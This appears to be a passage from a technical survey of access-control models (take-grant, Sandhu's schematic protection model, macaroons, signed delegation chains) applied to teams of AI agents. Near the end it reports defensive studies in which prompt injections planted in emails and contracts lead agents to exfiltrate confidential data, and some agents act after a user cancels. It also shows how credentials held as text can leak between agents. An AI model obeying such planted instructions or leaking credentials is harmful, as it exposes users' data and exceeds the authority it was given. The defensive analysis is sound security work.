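### Information travels further than rights

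Suppose the company now removes the orchestrator's "grant" right over the coder. The right to read the vault can no longer leave the coder, but the passwords still can. Bishop and Snyder call a transfer of rights *de jure* and a transfer of information *de facto*. They add four rules for *de facto* transfers, which draw dashed arrows to show where information could flow without changing anyone's rights.

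| Rule | Situation | Who must act | Dashed "read" arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | *x* can read *y*, and *z* can write to *y* | *x* and *z* | from *x* to *z* |
| Pass | *y* can read *z* and write to *x* | *y* | from *x* to *z* |
| Spy | *x* can read *y*, and *y* can read *z* | *x* and *y* | from *x* to *z* |
| Find | *z* can write to *y*, and *y* can write to *x* | *y* and *z* | from *x* to *z* |

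The coder may send messages to the orchestrator, which amounts to writing to it. By the pass rule, the orchestrator can learn whatever the coder reads in the vault. The orchestrator may message the tester, so the passwords can reach the tester too, although neither the orchestrator nor the tester ever has a right to open the vault.

Information can also spread through a combination of the two kinds of transfer when neither is enough alone. Bishop and Snyder found the exact conditions under which this can happen, and an algorithm can again check them in linear time. Swapping "read" and "write" in their rules gives a test for who can send information to whom. They present the four rules as a representative sample, so a system with other routes for information would need other rules.

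The two kinds of transfer are less distinct for agents than they may look. Bishop describes a capability as permissions encoded as information, and notes that systems normally keep capabilities where ordinary processes cannot get at them. A password in a model's context has no such protection. The coder can paste it into a message, and whoever receives it can log in. If agents hold their credentials as readable text, the right to send a message has the same effect as "grant", and all the agents that can message one another are effectively on one island. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a remedy in which a custodian keeps the credentials, checks each request against the agent's permissions and carries out the operation itself.

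### One-way links

Lockman and Minsky (1982), in *Unidirectional Transport of Rights and Take–Grant Control*, regard the two-way flow as a defect. If rights can move from one subject to another under take-grant rules, nothing can prevent them from moving back. They attribute this to the rule that a right held by the sender is enough to authorize a transfer. They propose a "Take-Receive" model that allows one-way channels.

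Sandhu (1991), in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model*, compares several other variants that change what counts as a link. In take-grant, rights can pass from *U* to *V* if either *V* holds "take" over *U* or *U* holds "grant" over *V*. A take-only or grant-only system uses only one of these conditions. A send-receive system requires both that *U* be allowed to send to *V* and that *V* be allowed to receive from *U*.

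Dropping "take" would block the last step of the vault example. Nobody holds "grant" over the orchestrator, so nobody could give it the right to read the vault. But the orchestrator could create a new agent instead of a folder and let the coder grant the right to that agent. The orchestrator could then instruct this child to read the vault. A one-way rule limits which rights enter the orchestrator's row of the matrix but does little to limit what the orchestrator can get done.

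### The price of a quick answer

Take-grant is easy to analyse because it treats all rights and all subjects alike. An agent with "grant" over another can give that agent any right it holds itself, so the company cannot specify that coders may pass on "read" but never "write", or that testers may receive only "read". The model also cannot express the "meta-permissions" that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which would govern which permissions a delegator may hand on. Sandhu describes the model's limited expressive power as a deliberate way to avoid the undecidability of the general case.

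As a result, the test often gives a quick but unhelpful "yes". A team of agents with working links between parents and children is one large island, so a designer can tell without running the test that any right held on it can spread. A "no" is more useful because it holds for any behaviour by any number of agents, including agents that do not exist yet.

A designer can also ensure that the answer is "no". After the orchestrator has given the coder its starting rights, it can remove its own "take" and "grant" rights over the coder. If the coder holds neither right over anything and nobody else holds either over the coder, none of the rules can restore the link. The coder is then alone on its island, where it can create descendants but cannot exchange rights with the rest of the team. A harness could remove these rights automatically at every spawn instead of relying on the orchestrator's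 model to do it. The coder and the rest of the team could still exchange messages, which might contain passwords.

Bishop's 1984 thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concludes that the model can find security flaws in existing computer systems with suitable extensions, and the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel use an abstract take-grant model to study its protection mechanisms. But Sandhu notes that small changes to the rules lead to dramatically different behaviour, so a proof about the original four rules may not hold if a fifth is added. For example, a rule that lets coders create testers but not other coders needs a way to tell the two apart, which take-grant does not have.

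## Which patterns of agent creation keep leakage decidable

In *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988), Sandhu sorted subjects and objects into types and wrote the rules for types instead of individuals, so that he could tell coders from testers and still predict leaks. Whether an algorithm can decide safety then depends mainly on which types may create which.

### Types, tickets and links

The designer starts with finite lists of types and rights. Every subject and object has one type, which never changes. In the running example, the subject types are orchestrator, coder and tester, and repository is an object type.

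Subjects hold their rights as tickets. A ticket is a capability with a single right, such as "write" over one particular repository. It may carry a copy flag, as in Lampson's scheme. An agent A can pass a ticket to an agent B only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A holds the ticket with the copy flag.
2. There is a link from A to B. The designer defines links in terms of the tickets that A and B hold for each other or for themselves. For example, A might have a link to B whenever A holds "grant" over B.
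3. The filter function for that kind of link allows the transfer. For each pair of subject types, it lists the kinds of ticket that may pass and whether the copy may keep its flag.

Links come and go with the tickets, but the filters are part of a scheme that nobody can change once the system is running. The company might choose these filters:

| From | To | Tickets that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Coder | "read" over repositories, with the flag; "write" over repositories, without it |
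| Coder | Tester | "read" over repositories, without the flag |
| Any other pair | | none |

A coder can now pass on "read" but never "write", a restriction that take-grant could not express. Filters can also control who receives permission to pass rights on. In one of Sandhu's examples, releasing an internal document to outsiders requires a "broadcast" ticket. The filter lets this ticket pass only from the department head to senior members, so the head cannot authorize junior members to release documents.

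A filter may describe a rule that the harness enforces or an assumption about how agents behave. If the company trusts its orchestrators never to give coders "write", it can remove that entry from the table before the analysis. Sandhu allows this, but the answer may be wrong if an orchestrator does give a coder "write".

The scheme also contains a can-create relation, which lists the types that each type may create. This relation can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each type to each type it can create. Every arrow has a create-rule that determines which tickets the parent and child receive. A create-rule can only give out tickets for the parent and the child themselves, so a new coder starts with no rights over the repository. In these terms, a harness that gives children their rights when it spawns them is creating each agent and then copying tickets to it. In this example, each parent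 receives "grant" over its child, and the child receives nothing.

### Unfolding the team

If the graph has no cycles, the analysis can replace an unlimited number of possible agents with a few representatives. Each agent in the starting state creates one child of every type it may create. The children do the same, until no agent has any left to create. Our orchestrator creates one coder, the coder creates one tester, and the process stops because testers cannot create agents.

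The analysis then stops creating agents and copies permissions wherever the rules allow until nothing changes. The orchestrator passes "read" and "write" to the coder, and the coder passes "read" to the tester. "Deploy" stays with the orchestrator, and no tester can obtain "write". Both conclusions would also hold for a team of a thousand coders with a thousand testers each.

One child per type is enough because the scheme gives siblings of the same type the same tickets at creation and applies the same filters to them. The rules never require a ticket to be absent, so extra tickets cannot stop an agent from doing something. A single coder can therefore collect every ticket that any of its coder siblings might have collected and take their place in any leak. Sandhu calls this representative a surrogate. Agents in the starting state represent themselves because they may start with different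 tickets.

All the creation has to come first because a new agent can open a route between old ones. In one of Sandhu's examples, a link requires a "send" ticket at one end and a "receive" ticket at the other. Agent A has a link to B, but B has none to A. A creates C, which has a link to A, and A then gives B a "send" ticket for C. B can now pass tickets to A through C, a route that an analysis of A and B alone would miss.

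Sandhu describes how tickets spread with a flow function. For any two agents A and B, flow(A, B) is the set containing every kind of ticket that can travel from A to B, directly or through other agents. A ticket that passes through other agents must keep its copy flag on every link except the last. In the example, the flow from the orchestrator to the tester contains only "read" over repositories.

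Without deletion, links and flows can only grow. The flow between the starting agents has only finitely many possible values, so it must eventually reach a maximum, even if new agents keep appearing. By the theorem for graphs without cycles, the unfolded team reaches this maximum. An agent can then obtain a copied ticket exactly when the flow to it from some agent that started with a copyable version includes that kind of ticket.

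The calculation is manageable. With *n* agents after unfolding, *k* kinds of ticket and *N* kinds of link, computing the flow once takes on the order of *kn*³ steps. There can be at most *Nn*² links, so the flow needs recomputing at most that many times, and the whole calculation takes at most on the order of *Nkn*⁵ steps.

The number of types can be a bigger problem than the number of agents. With 20 types, one starting agent unfolds into 20 agents if each type can create only the next, but into 2^19, or 524,288, if each type can create every later type. Sandhu considers this exponential growth tolerable because it depends on the number of types, which the designer controls, and arises only when the graph of which types can create which has very many arrows.

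### An agent that creates its own type

Suppose coders may create other coders. The graph now has a loop, meaning an arrow from a type to itself, and the unfolding would never end. Safety is still decidable if the create-rule for the loop is what Sandhu calls attenuating. This requires two things:

1. Every ticket that the rule gives the child, it also gives the parent.
2. If the rule gives the parent a ticket for the child, it also gives the parent the corresponding ticket for itself.

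The reason for requirement 1 is that a child should not start with more tickets than its parent.

Requirement 2 concerns who can give rights to the child. Suppose a coder receives a copyable "grant" ticket for its helper but has no such ticket for itself, and it gives a copy to the orchestrator of another team. If the filters permit, that orchestrator can now give the helper rights over the other team's repository, but it has no link through which to give them to the coder. The helper, which started with no rights, can therefore receive rights that its parent, the coder, cannot. If the coder also had a copyable "grant" ticket for itself, it could give the orchestrator a copy of that too, opening the same route to itself.

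When both requirements hold, the analysis can treat the coder as if it had created itself. The coder already has every ticket that creating itself would produce, so it can represent an endless line of descendants of its own type. The algorithm ignores the loops while unfolding the graph, then has each agent of a self-creating type create one child of that type, in case the create-rule gives the parent new tickets for itself.

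A harness can often meet requirement 2 by leaving out the copy flag. If a coder receives an uncopyable "grant" ticket for its helper, the create-rule must also give the coder an uncopyable "grant" ticket for itself, but that ticket is useless, so adding it changes nothing. The parent may also create a child with fewer tickets than the rule allows, because the analysis treats the rule as an upper limit.

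Some rules that fail the test can be rewritten to pass it. In take-grant, a parent receives copyable "take" and "grant" tickets for its child but not for itself. Sandhu splits the single subject type into initial subjects and created subjects, and gives created subjects these tickets for themselves when they create others. This doesn't change the worst case, because their own creators could have passed them those tickets anyway.

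### Two meanings of attenuation

Agent designers usually use "attenuation" for a different rule, under which a child's grant must be a subset of its parent's. That rule applies to every spawn and covers rights over repositories, files and services. Sandhu's condition applies only when an agent creates another of its own type, and only to the tickets that the parent and child receive for each other and for themselves. It does not limit what the child may obtain later.

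A system can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose the scheme lets coders open a password vault that orchestrators cannot. Orchestrators and coders are different types, so an orchestrator creating a coder is not a loop and Sandhu's condition does not apply, but the coder has a right that its parent lacks. Sandhu gives an example in which an ordinary user creates a powerful system manager to experiment with in isolation. Conversely, a coder that gives its helper no rights obeys the subset rule, but it violates Sandhu's condition if it receives a copyable "grant" ticket for the helper and none for itself.

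The subset rule also limits the authority descendants may hold, whereas Sandhu's condition ensures only that an algorithm can work out what that authority is. It could still be far too much.

### Cycles through several types

If testers can now create orchestrators, perhaps because a failed test sometimes reveals a problem big enough to need a new team, the graph runs from orchestrator to coder to tester and back to orchestrator. Unfolding it produces a second orchestrator, then a second coder and tester, and never stops.

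Sandhu's attenuating condition lets the first orchestrator stand in for the second in a loop, but not here, because the condition compares a parent with a child of the same type, and the second orchestrator's parent is a tester. That tester holds "grant" over the second orchestrator, while nobody holds "grant" over the first. If the filters allowed it, the tester could give the second orchestrator tickets that the first could never receive.

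Sandhu (1992), in *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates*, proved that safety is undecidable when the creation graph may contain arbitrary cycles. With a cycle, each new generation can have different links from the one before, so an endless chain of agents can store an unlimited amount of information. A graph without cycles also allows any number of agents, but it limits the length of each chain. Any further agents are siblings, which a single surrogate can represent.

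*Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce, 2006) builds such a chain in a proof about a different model. The proof simulates a Turing machine much as the 1976 proof does, with an attribute named "parent" linking each new tape cell to its neighbour.

This particular team is easy to analyse, even though leakage is undecidable for cyclic schemes in general. The filters in the table prevent testers from passing anything to the orchestrators they create, so neither those orchestrators nor any agents below them ever receive "deploy", however many times the cycle repeats.

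A variation on Sandhu's surrogates gives a cautious test for any scheme of this kind, with or without cycles. One stand-in represents all the coders that could ever be created, another all the created testers and a third all the created orchestrators. Each stand-in holds every ticket that any agent it represents could receive. The stand-ins are finite in number, and because extra tickets never block an action, they can do at least as much as the real agents. If no stand-in can obtain "deploy", no created agent can. If a stand-in can obtain it, the result may be a false alarm, because the stand-in may combine tickets that no single agent could hold together.

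The company could also remove the cycle. It could have testers create a new type, "junior orchestrator", which cannot create coders. Or it could merge all three roles into a single type and use an attenuating create-rule, but then the filters could no longer distinguish coders from testers.

### Several parents and the typed access matrix

In the schematic model, every new subject or object has one creator. Researchers tried to show that this model could express everything that Harrison and colleagues' commands can express without deletion, but did not succeed. Ammann and Sandhu then extended the model to let several parents create a child jointly, and proved that the extended model can express all of this. It also keeps the original model's favourable safety results. In systems without deletion, creation by several parents is strictly more powerful than creation by one.

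Sandhu uses joint creation to handle documents whose originator must control who reads them. Suppose Tom lets Dick read a document but doesn't want him to pass it on. A ban on sharing the original is easy to enforce, but a malicious program running for Dick might copy the text into a new file and share that. In Sandhu's solution, Dick's program and the document jointly create a confined reader, which reads the document so that the program never does. The reader's type allows it to read that document but never to write to or create anything.

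A coder could use a confined reader in the same way to consult a sensitive file, but existing harnesses would undermine the confinement because they return a child's final message to its parent. Returning a message is a form of writing, and the message could contain the whole file.

This example comes from Sandhu's typed access matrix, which gives a type to each parameter in the commands of Harrison and colleagues. For each command, the creation graph has an arrow from the type of every existing participant to the type of everything the command creates. In the confined-reader example, arrows run from the program's type and the document's type to the reader's type.

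To unfold such a system, the algorithm sorts the creating commands so that possible parents come before their children. It then applies each command once to every combination of parents. Suppose the system starts with one orchestrator and one coder. One command lets an orchestrator create a coder, and another lets an orchestrator and a coder jointly create a tester. The first command adds a second coder. The second adds two testers, one for each pairing of the orchestrator with a coder. The unfolding is then complete, with five agents.

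If nothing is ever deleted and the creation graph has no cycles, safety is decidable but NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The problem is just as hard without creation. As in the 1976 model, one command with many parameters can be enough to make it NP-hard.

Limiting commands to three parameters solves this. For graphs without cycles, deciding safety then takes time polynomial in the size of the starting matrix. The SPAWN_READER command from the running example already meets this limit, since its parameters are the parent, child and repository. The designer would still have to give those parameters types, such as orchestrator for the parent and tester for the child, so that agents of a single type can no longer create each other.

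Commands with three parameters can express any system that has no deletion. Two parameters are too few, because a command involving two parents and a child needs three. Rewriting long commands as short ones doesn't provide a fast method for the NP-hard cases, because it can introduce cycles into the graph.

### Attributes instead of types

Many modern systems base access on attributes that can change, such as a user's department or a file's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues studied usage control, in which exercising a right may itself change attributes. For instance, anonymous users may read a document ten times, and each reading lowers a counter. Agents have comparable attributes, such as whether a human has approved their plan or whether they have read untrusted text.

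Safety is undecidable for these systems in general. Zhang and colleagues showed that it is decidable if every attribute has a finite set of possible values and nobody can create anything. They showed that it is also decidable with some creation, if three conditions hold. The graph of which attribute combinations can create which must have no cycles. Every creation must change the parent's attributes as well as set the child's. A parent must never be able to return to a combination from which it has already created something. Together, these conditions limit the total number of objects that can ever exist.

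Rajkumar and Sandhu, in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains* (2016), proved that leakage is decidable if each attribute has finitely many possible values, even when agents can create others without limit and in any pattern, including cycles. If access depends only on attributes, two agents with the same values are interchangeable, so the algorithm can track which combinations of values are reachable rather than individual agents. To check a particular agent and file, the analyst adds a colour attribute, marks those two red and everything else white, and asks whether a red agent can gain the right over a red file.

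This is consistent with the result on cyclic creation, because a finite attribute cannot identify individual agents when their number is unlimited. An agent's record can contain "tester" or "approved", but not the name of its parent. Agents therefore cannot form the linked chain that serves as a Turing machine's tape. Many harnesses need such links, for example to let an orchestrator stop only its own coders.

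The problem is still PSPACE-hard, so the algorithm may be slow. Rajkumar and Sandhu point out in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains* that a single attribute with infinitely many possible values can make safety undecidable, even if nobody creates anything. So if a harness's permission rules can compute with free-form text or unlimited counters, there is no general guarantee that its safety is decidable, even with a fixed number of agents.

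### When revocation can be ignored

The schematic model cannot revoke tickets or delete agents, although every real harness needs to do both. Sandhu justifies this omission with a restoration principle, under which the analysis can ignore any revocation that someone could undo. For example, if the orchestrator revokes the coder's "write" ticket, it can copy the ticket to the coder again, so the worst case is the same as if the ticket had never been revoked.

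Tickets from the starting state or from a create-rule may be impossible to restore once removed, because nobody can create that particular agent again. Sandhu's exact results therefore assume these tickets are permanent. Deleting an agent makes no difference if someone can create an equivalent replacement. This is generally possible for agents created later, but not for those present at the start.

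Some permissions are meant to expire permanently, such as a human's approval for a single deployment. Sandhu notes that a model without deletion cannot represent a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, or one that an agent gives up by passing it on. If the rules never test for the absence of a right, the analysis can safely ignore expiry. It may report a leak that could not happen, but it will not miss a real one.

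Tripunitara and Li showed that an analysis that ignores deletions could miss leaks under the 1976 definition, but Sandhu asks only whether an agent can ever hold the right.

Because the analysis leaves out revocation, a "no" to whether a right can leak does not depend on the revocation mechanism working. But the analysis also does not account for how revocation can shorten the time in which an agent could misuse a right.

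### Roles written at run time

In 1988, Sandhu conjectured that most, if not all, schemes of practical interest could be written without cycles and with attenuating loops. Sandhu had found no realistic exception and observed that organisations are usually hierarchical. Sandhu later strengthened the case by fitting several established models into this class, including take-grant and the Bell-LaPadula model, which the military uses for classified information. Li and Tripunitara's cubic-time algorithm for Graham and Denning's scheme supports the broader idea that useful policies tend to be decidable.

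The conjecture is less likely to hold for agents than for departments. A junior employee does not normally appoint a new department head, but a coder agent with a large problem might sensibly start an orchestrator to divide it up. If orchestrators also start coders, this creates a cycle, which a designer can often remove by merging or splitting agent types, with some loss of precision.

Agents that write new roles while the system is running can violate a more basic assumption of Sandhu's theorem, that the list of types is finite and fixed at set-up. A role that is only a system prompt does not affect the analysis, which already assumes that the model will do anything its rights allow. A "security reviewer" and a "documentation writer" with the same permissions are the same type. But if the role's file also determines which tools the agent gets, which agents it may create and what it may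 pass on, writing the file adds a new type.

Avoiding cycles doesn't help when the list of types can grow forever. One role could write a second, which writes a third, and so on. The unfolding would never finish, even though the graph would have no cycles.

The harness can restore the guarantee by letting agents write any instructions but making them choose permissions from a fixed menu. Ten on-or-off permissions, for example, give 1,024 possible types. An agent that writes a role then only chooses among types the designer has already analysed. This does not work if a role file can connect the new agent to an outside server with kinds of rights that are not on the menu.

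A fixed menu can still allow cycles, for instance if a read-only role may create a role that can write. If each role may create only roles whose permissions are a subset of its own, two different roles cannot create each other, directly or through others, because each role's permissions would have to be a subset of the other's. The only cycles left are loops, where a role can create new agents with the same role, and safety is decidable if the create-rules for these loops are attenuating in Sandhu's sense.

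The full analysis could still take a lot of computation. Starting from one agent with all ten permissions, Sandhu's unfolding would create more than 200 million agents, one for every possible sequence of shrinking roles. The cautious test uses one stand-in per type, so it would need at most 1,024 stand-ins for all the created agents.

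## Narrowing rights at every delegation

A role that can create only roles with a subset of its own permissions can never give a new agent more permissions than it has. Many recent agent designs apply the same idea to every grant. This limits the permissions of a whole tree of agents without any analysis of types or creation graphs, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The subset rule

Write G(*a*) for the grant of agent *a*. When a parent *p* asks for a child *c*, the harness checks that

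G(*c*) ⊆ G(*p*),

meaning that every right in the child's grant is also in the parent's. In the running example, the orchestrator holds "read", "write" and "deploy" over the repository, so it may give the coder "read" and "write". If the coder asks for a helper with "read" and "deploy", the check fails. The harness of Eisenach and colleagues then refuses the whole request instead of trimming it to fit.

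*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the rule to skills, third-party add-ons that agents install and that may call one another. Each skill has an access level for each resource (none, read, write or admin), and a skill that calls another can't give it a higher level than its own.

Many real permissions are harder to compare than access levels. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records. A program can't tell this from the wording, so somebody has to define how the two compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) leaves that ordering to each application domain. The ordering must at least be transitive, meaning that if A is no wider than B, and B is no wider than C, then A is no wider than C. Otherwise, a series of delegations that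 each seem harmless could produce a wider permission than the original.

### Proof of the root ceiling

The root ceiling is the bound that no descendant ever holds a right outside the first agent's grant. Bhardwaj proves it by induction on the length of the chain. Let *a*₀ be the first agent, *a*₁ its child, and so on. The subset rule gives G(*a*₁) ⊆ G(*a*₀). Suppose the bound holds for *a*ₖ, which then spawns *a*ₖ₊₁. The rule gives G(*a*ₖ₊₁) ⊆ G(*a*ₖ), and G(*a*ₖ) ⊆ G(*a*₀) by assumption, so G(*a*ₖ₊₁) ⊆ G(*a*₀). The bound therefore holds at every depth and for any number of agents, whatever requests their models generate.

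This version assumes that grants never change after a spawn. If agents can also pass rights to one another later, the induction has to run over the system's steps. At the start, the first agent is alone and holds its starting grant, *R*. Suppose that after some number of steps, nobody in the tree holds anything outside *R*. The next step is a spawn, a transfer or a removal. In a spawn or transfer, the giver passes on only rights it holds, all of which are in *R*. A removal adds no rights. So nobody holds anything outside *R* after that step either.

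A later transfer can still give a child a right that its parent lacks. Suppose the tester, which holds only "read", spawns a helper, and the coder later gives that helper "write". The helper now exceeds the tester's rights, although "write" is still within the orchestrator's grant.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a check that closes this gap. Whenever an agent tries to act, the system allows only rights granted to everyone in the chain of delegation, from the person who started the job down to that agent. When the helper works for the tester, its "write" right has no effect, because the tester's grant does not include it.

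### What the proof assumes

Nobody can hold a right over something that does not exist yet, so *R* cannot list the branches and folders that agents will create during the job. The ceiling applies only to things that existed at the start. Eisenach and colleagues found that the plain version of the bound fails one level down for this reason, so their version allows for the ancestors' own references.

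The proof also assumes that agents can't forge rights. This is easy to ensure if the harness keeps the record of rights where no agent can write to it. If agents carry their rights as tokens, preventing forgery depends on cryptography.

Every transfer must go through the check. Bhardwaj lists four ways for a skill to obtain a capability: hold it from the start, create the thing it refers to, receive it from the skill's own creator, or be introduced to it by another holder. A check that runs only at the spawn misses introductions. Eisenach and colleagues also check later grants, comparing each with the rights of the agent that issues it, which may be a grandparent. Claude Code allows a definition file to connect a child to an outside server, and no such comparison covers that transfer.

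An agent must also get its rights from only one source. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that delegation can branch and merge. *VERA* (2026) describes a task agent that receives authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent, and specialists that several orchestrators share. Suppose one team lets such a specialist read customer records and another lets it publish to a website. Each team passes on only a right it has, but the specialist ends up with both rights, which neither team had. The agent's ceiling is the union of its sources' grants, which can be much broader than any one of them.

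Finally, nothing may turn a right into a stronger one. Lampson's owners break this condition, because an agent that owns the repository can give out "deploy" without holding it. A software update can break it too. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a storage service that offers only reading and later adds a "delete" operation. Old tokens that never mentioned operations would then permit deletion. The paper suggests refusing the new operation to all existing tokens.

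### Why this does not contradict the 1976 theorem

Agents that follow the subset rule can create other agents without limit, and no general algorithm can decide safety for systems with unlimited creation. The short proof for the subset rule is consistent with this result because it establishes only that no agent in the tree obtains a right outside *R*. It does not determine which agents will obtain which of the rights inside *R*.

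That finer question is easy if agents receive rights only when they are spawned, as with SPAWN_WRITER, or if any agent may give any right it holds to any other, as on a take-grant island.

The finer question becomes undecidable when agents can pass rights sideways or upward under conditions that depend on what other agents have done. Suppose the coder may give "write" to the tester, its sibling, but only after a chain of reviewers has finished checking the work. The reviewers are new agents, and the harness records each one's state and its link to the next. With suitable rules, reviewers can serve as the tape cells in the proof by Harrison and colleagues, and the harness spawns another whenever the simulated machine runs out of tape. The machine's final state appears in the matrix as the mark "finished". One more command connects the machine to the repository:

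```
command SHARE_WRITE(reviewer, coder, tester, repo)
  if   finished in (reviewer, reviewer) and
       write in (coder, repo)
  then enter write into (tester, repo)
end
```

The tester can obtain "write" exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can answer the question for every review procedure of this kind. The ceiling is as easy to prove as before, because the only command that passes on a right over the repository first checks that the giver holds it. If the orchestrator has no right over the customer database, the tester will never get one, however long the reviewers run. The reviewers' marks are rights over new agents and give no access to anything that existed at the start.

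Sandhu's theorem on cyclic creation leads to the same conclusion, since agents in that model can copy only tickets they already hold. Tallam notes that a program can check properties like the ceiling against the policy before any agent runs. A company that also wants to control which agents in the tree get "write" has to restrict later transfers, for example by banning them or by using types and filters.

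### Tokens that any holder can narrow

A harness that keeps all grants in one table can compare them directly. But agents may also use services run by other companies, which don't have access to that table. Birgisson and colleagues designed the macaroon for these cases. It is a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. They describe it as a generalization of work that goes back to the Amoeba operating system.

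Macaroons rely on a keyed digest called HMAC. It combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose the repository service has a secret key *K* and issues a token to the orchestrator. The orchestrator narrows it for the coder, and the coder narrows it again for a helper:

| Token for | Condition added | Signature |
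|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | none | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number) |
| Coder | operation is "read" or "write" | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, condition) |
| Helper | operation is "read" | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, condition) |

Each token contains the token number, the list of conditions (called caveats) and only the latest signature. The coder can use *s*₁ to add a condition and compute *s*₂, but it cannot work back to *s*₀ to remove the condition that the orchestrator added. When the helper makes a request, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with the token's. It then checks that the request meets every condition.

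This design avoids having to compare grants. A request must satisfy all the conditions, so adding a condition can only rule requests out. If one condition limits access to support records and another to one customer's case, the service checks both when the request arrives, so no one has to decide which is narrower.

A condition can also require proof from another party, for instance that a login service recently confirmed the user's identity. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and regard it as their main innovation. It lets a company add a check that the original service has no information about.

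Macaroons are also fast. On the test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA public-key signature. But only the issuing service can check an HMAC-based macaroon, because anyone else who had *K* could create new tokens.

A plain macaroon works for whoever holds it. An agent can therefore gain authority by collecting tokens from others, which violates the assumption that its authority comes from a single source. Tokens stored as readable text in a model's context are as easy to pass on as passwords. Conditions that tie a token to a particular user or network address reduce this risk.

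### Chains signed at each hop

With public-key signatures, the delegator signs each delegation with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Each hop in the chain then has its own signed record of who gave which rights to whom. In *Mandato* (2026), a grant is valid only if every signature and every narrowing step above it is valid. Delegation also cannot weaken supervision. If a parent needs human confirmation for an action, it cannot allow a child to perform that action automatically.

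In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system of this kind for agents that call tools. A policy engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, limited to one session, a short lifetime and a set number of calls. An agent may delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The new token must cover the same action and resource and have a smaller remaining delegation depth, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original. Because the action and resource must be identical, the system does not have to decide which of two permissions is narrower.

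When the child uses its token, a gateway in front of the tool checks the chain from the leaf to the root:

1. It verifies the delegator's signature on each hop.
2. It compares each hop's limits with a copy of the parent's limits, saved at the time of the delegation.
3. It confirms that nobody has revoked any hop.
4. It checks the original token's signature against the policy engine's key.

The gateway runs all of these checks at the time of the call, without relying on stored results, and lets the call through only if they all succeed. Processing a three-level chain took a median of about 151 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

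Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in the emails, documents and other data that agents read. Across 949 attacked tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On tasks without an attack, the agents' completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4.

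These results mostly concern other parts of the system, such as a check that the recipient of a payment did not come only from untrusted text. The evidence on delegation comes from small, controlled scenarios, where the system rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated right or reuse it in an unrelated session. A suite of 593 software tests also covered delegation, among other functions. Because the check is deterministic, the nine attempts are better read as a test for programming mistakes than as evidence about a model's behaviour, which would be weak with so few attempts.

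### DelegateGuard's five conditions

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a grant that also covers the movement of data. A label marks a kind of data, such as confidential contract text, and a sink is anywhere an agent can send data. In the paper's example, an orchestrator summarizes a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to another agent. A malicious clause in the contract instructs agents to send the contract's contents to an outside web address.

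| Part of the grant | Condition on the child's grant | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Same purpose or a part of it | summarize contract | format the summary |
| Labels | Subset | confidential contract text | confidential contract text |
| Operations | Subset | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | Subset | user, internal systems | user |
| Remaining depth | Strictly smaller | some number | a smaller number |

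The orchestrator cannot give the formatter the outside address as a sink, because the orchestrator's own grant does not include that address. When the formatter later tries to send something, the monitor checks that the formatter is the token's rightful holder, that the purpose, labels, operation and sink are all within its grant, and that nobody has revoked any token above the formatter's. The holder check makes a stolen token useless to another agent. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove by induction over the events that every permitted transfer of data has an unbroken chain of active, narrowing grants back to the user.

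The researchers combined five office workflows, three places to hide malicious instructions and three kinds of violation to create 45 attacks. The monitor blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the monitor matches its specification, because every attack attempted something the rules forbid. A run over 517,401 Enron emails tested only scale, since the monitor checks labels and never reads the text.

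Of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, which makes the need for such a monitor clearer. In longer conversations, where Qwen could retry after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it.

All nine leaks came from code review. The agent was allowed to post review comments that outsiders could read, so it could put the secret in one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores the content and amount of data. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, so if it allows harmless comments, it must also allow the leak.

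A fixed list of allowed sinks for each workflow, a much simpler defence, had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard in a scripted version of the workflows. In ten other cases, DelegateGuard's delegation-aware grants blocked every action that the fixed list permitted. In five of these, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the job. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink.

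### Taking rights back

Revocation limits how long an agent can misuse a right, but doesn't change the ceiling set at the root. In DelegateGuard, revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. This matters when work is queued, because an agent may start its part of a job after the user has cancelled the whole job.

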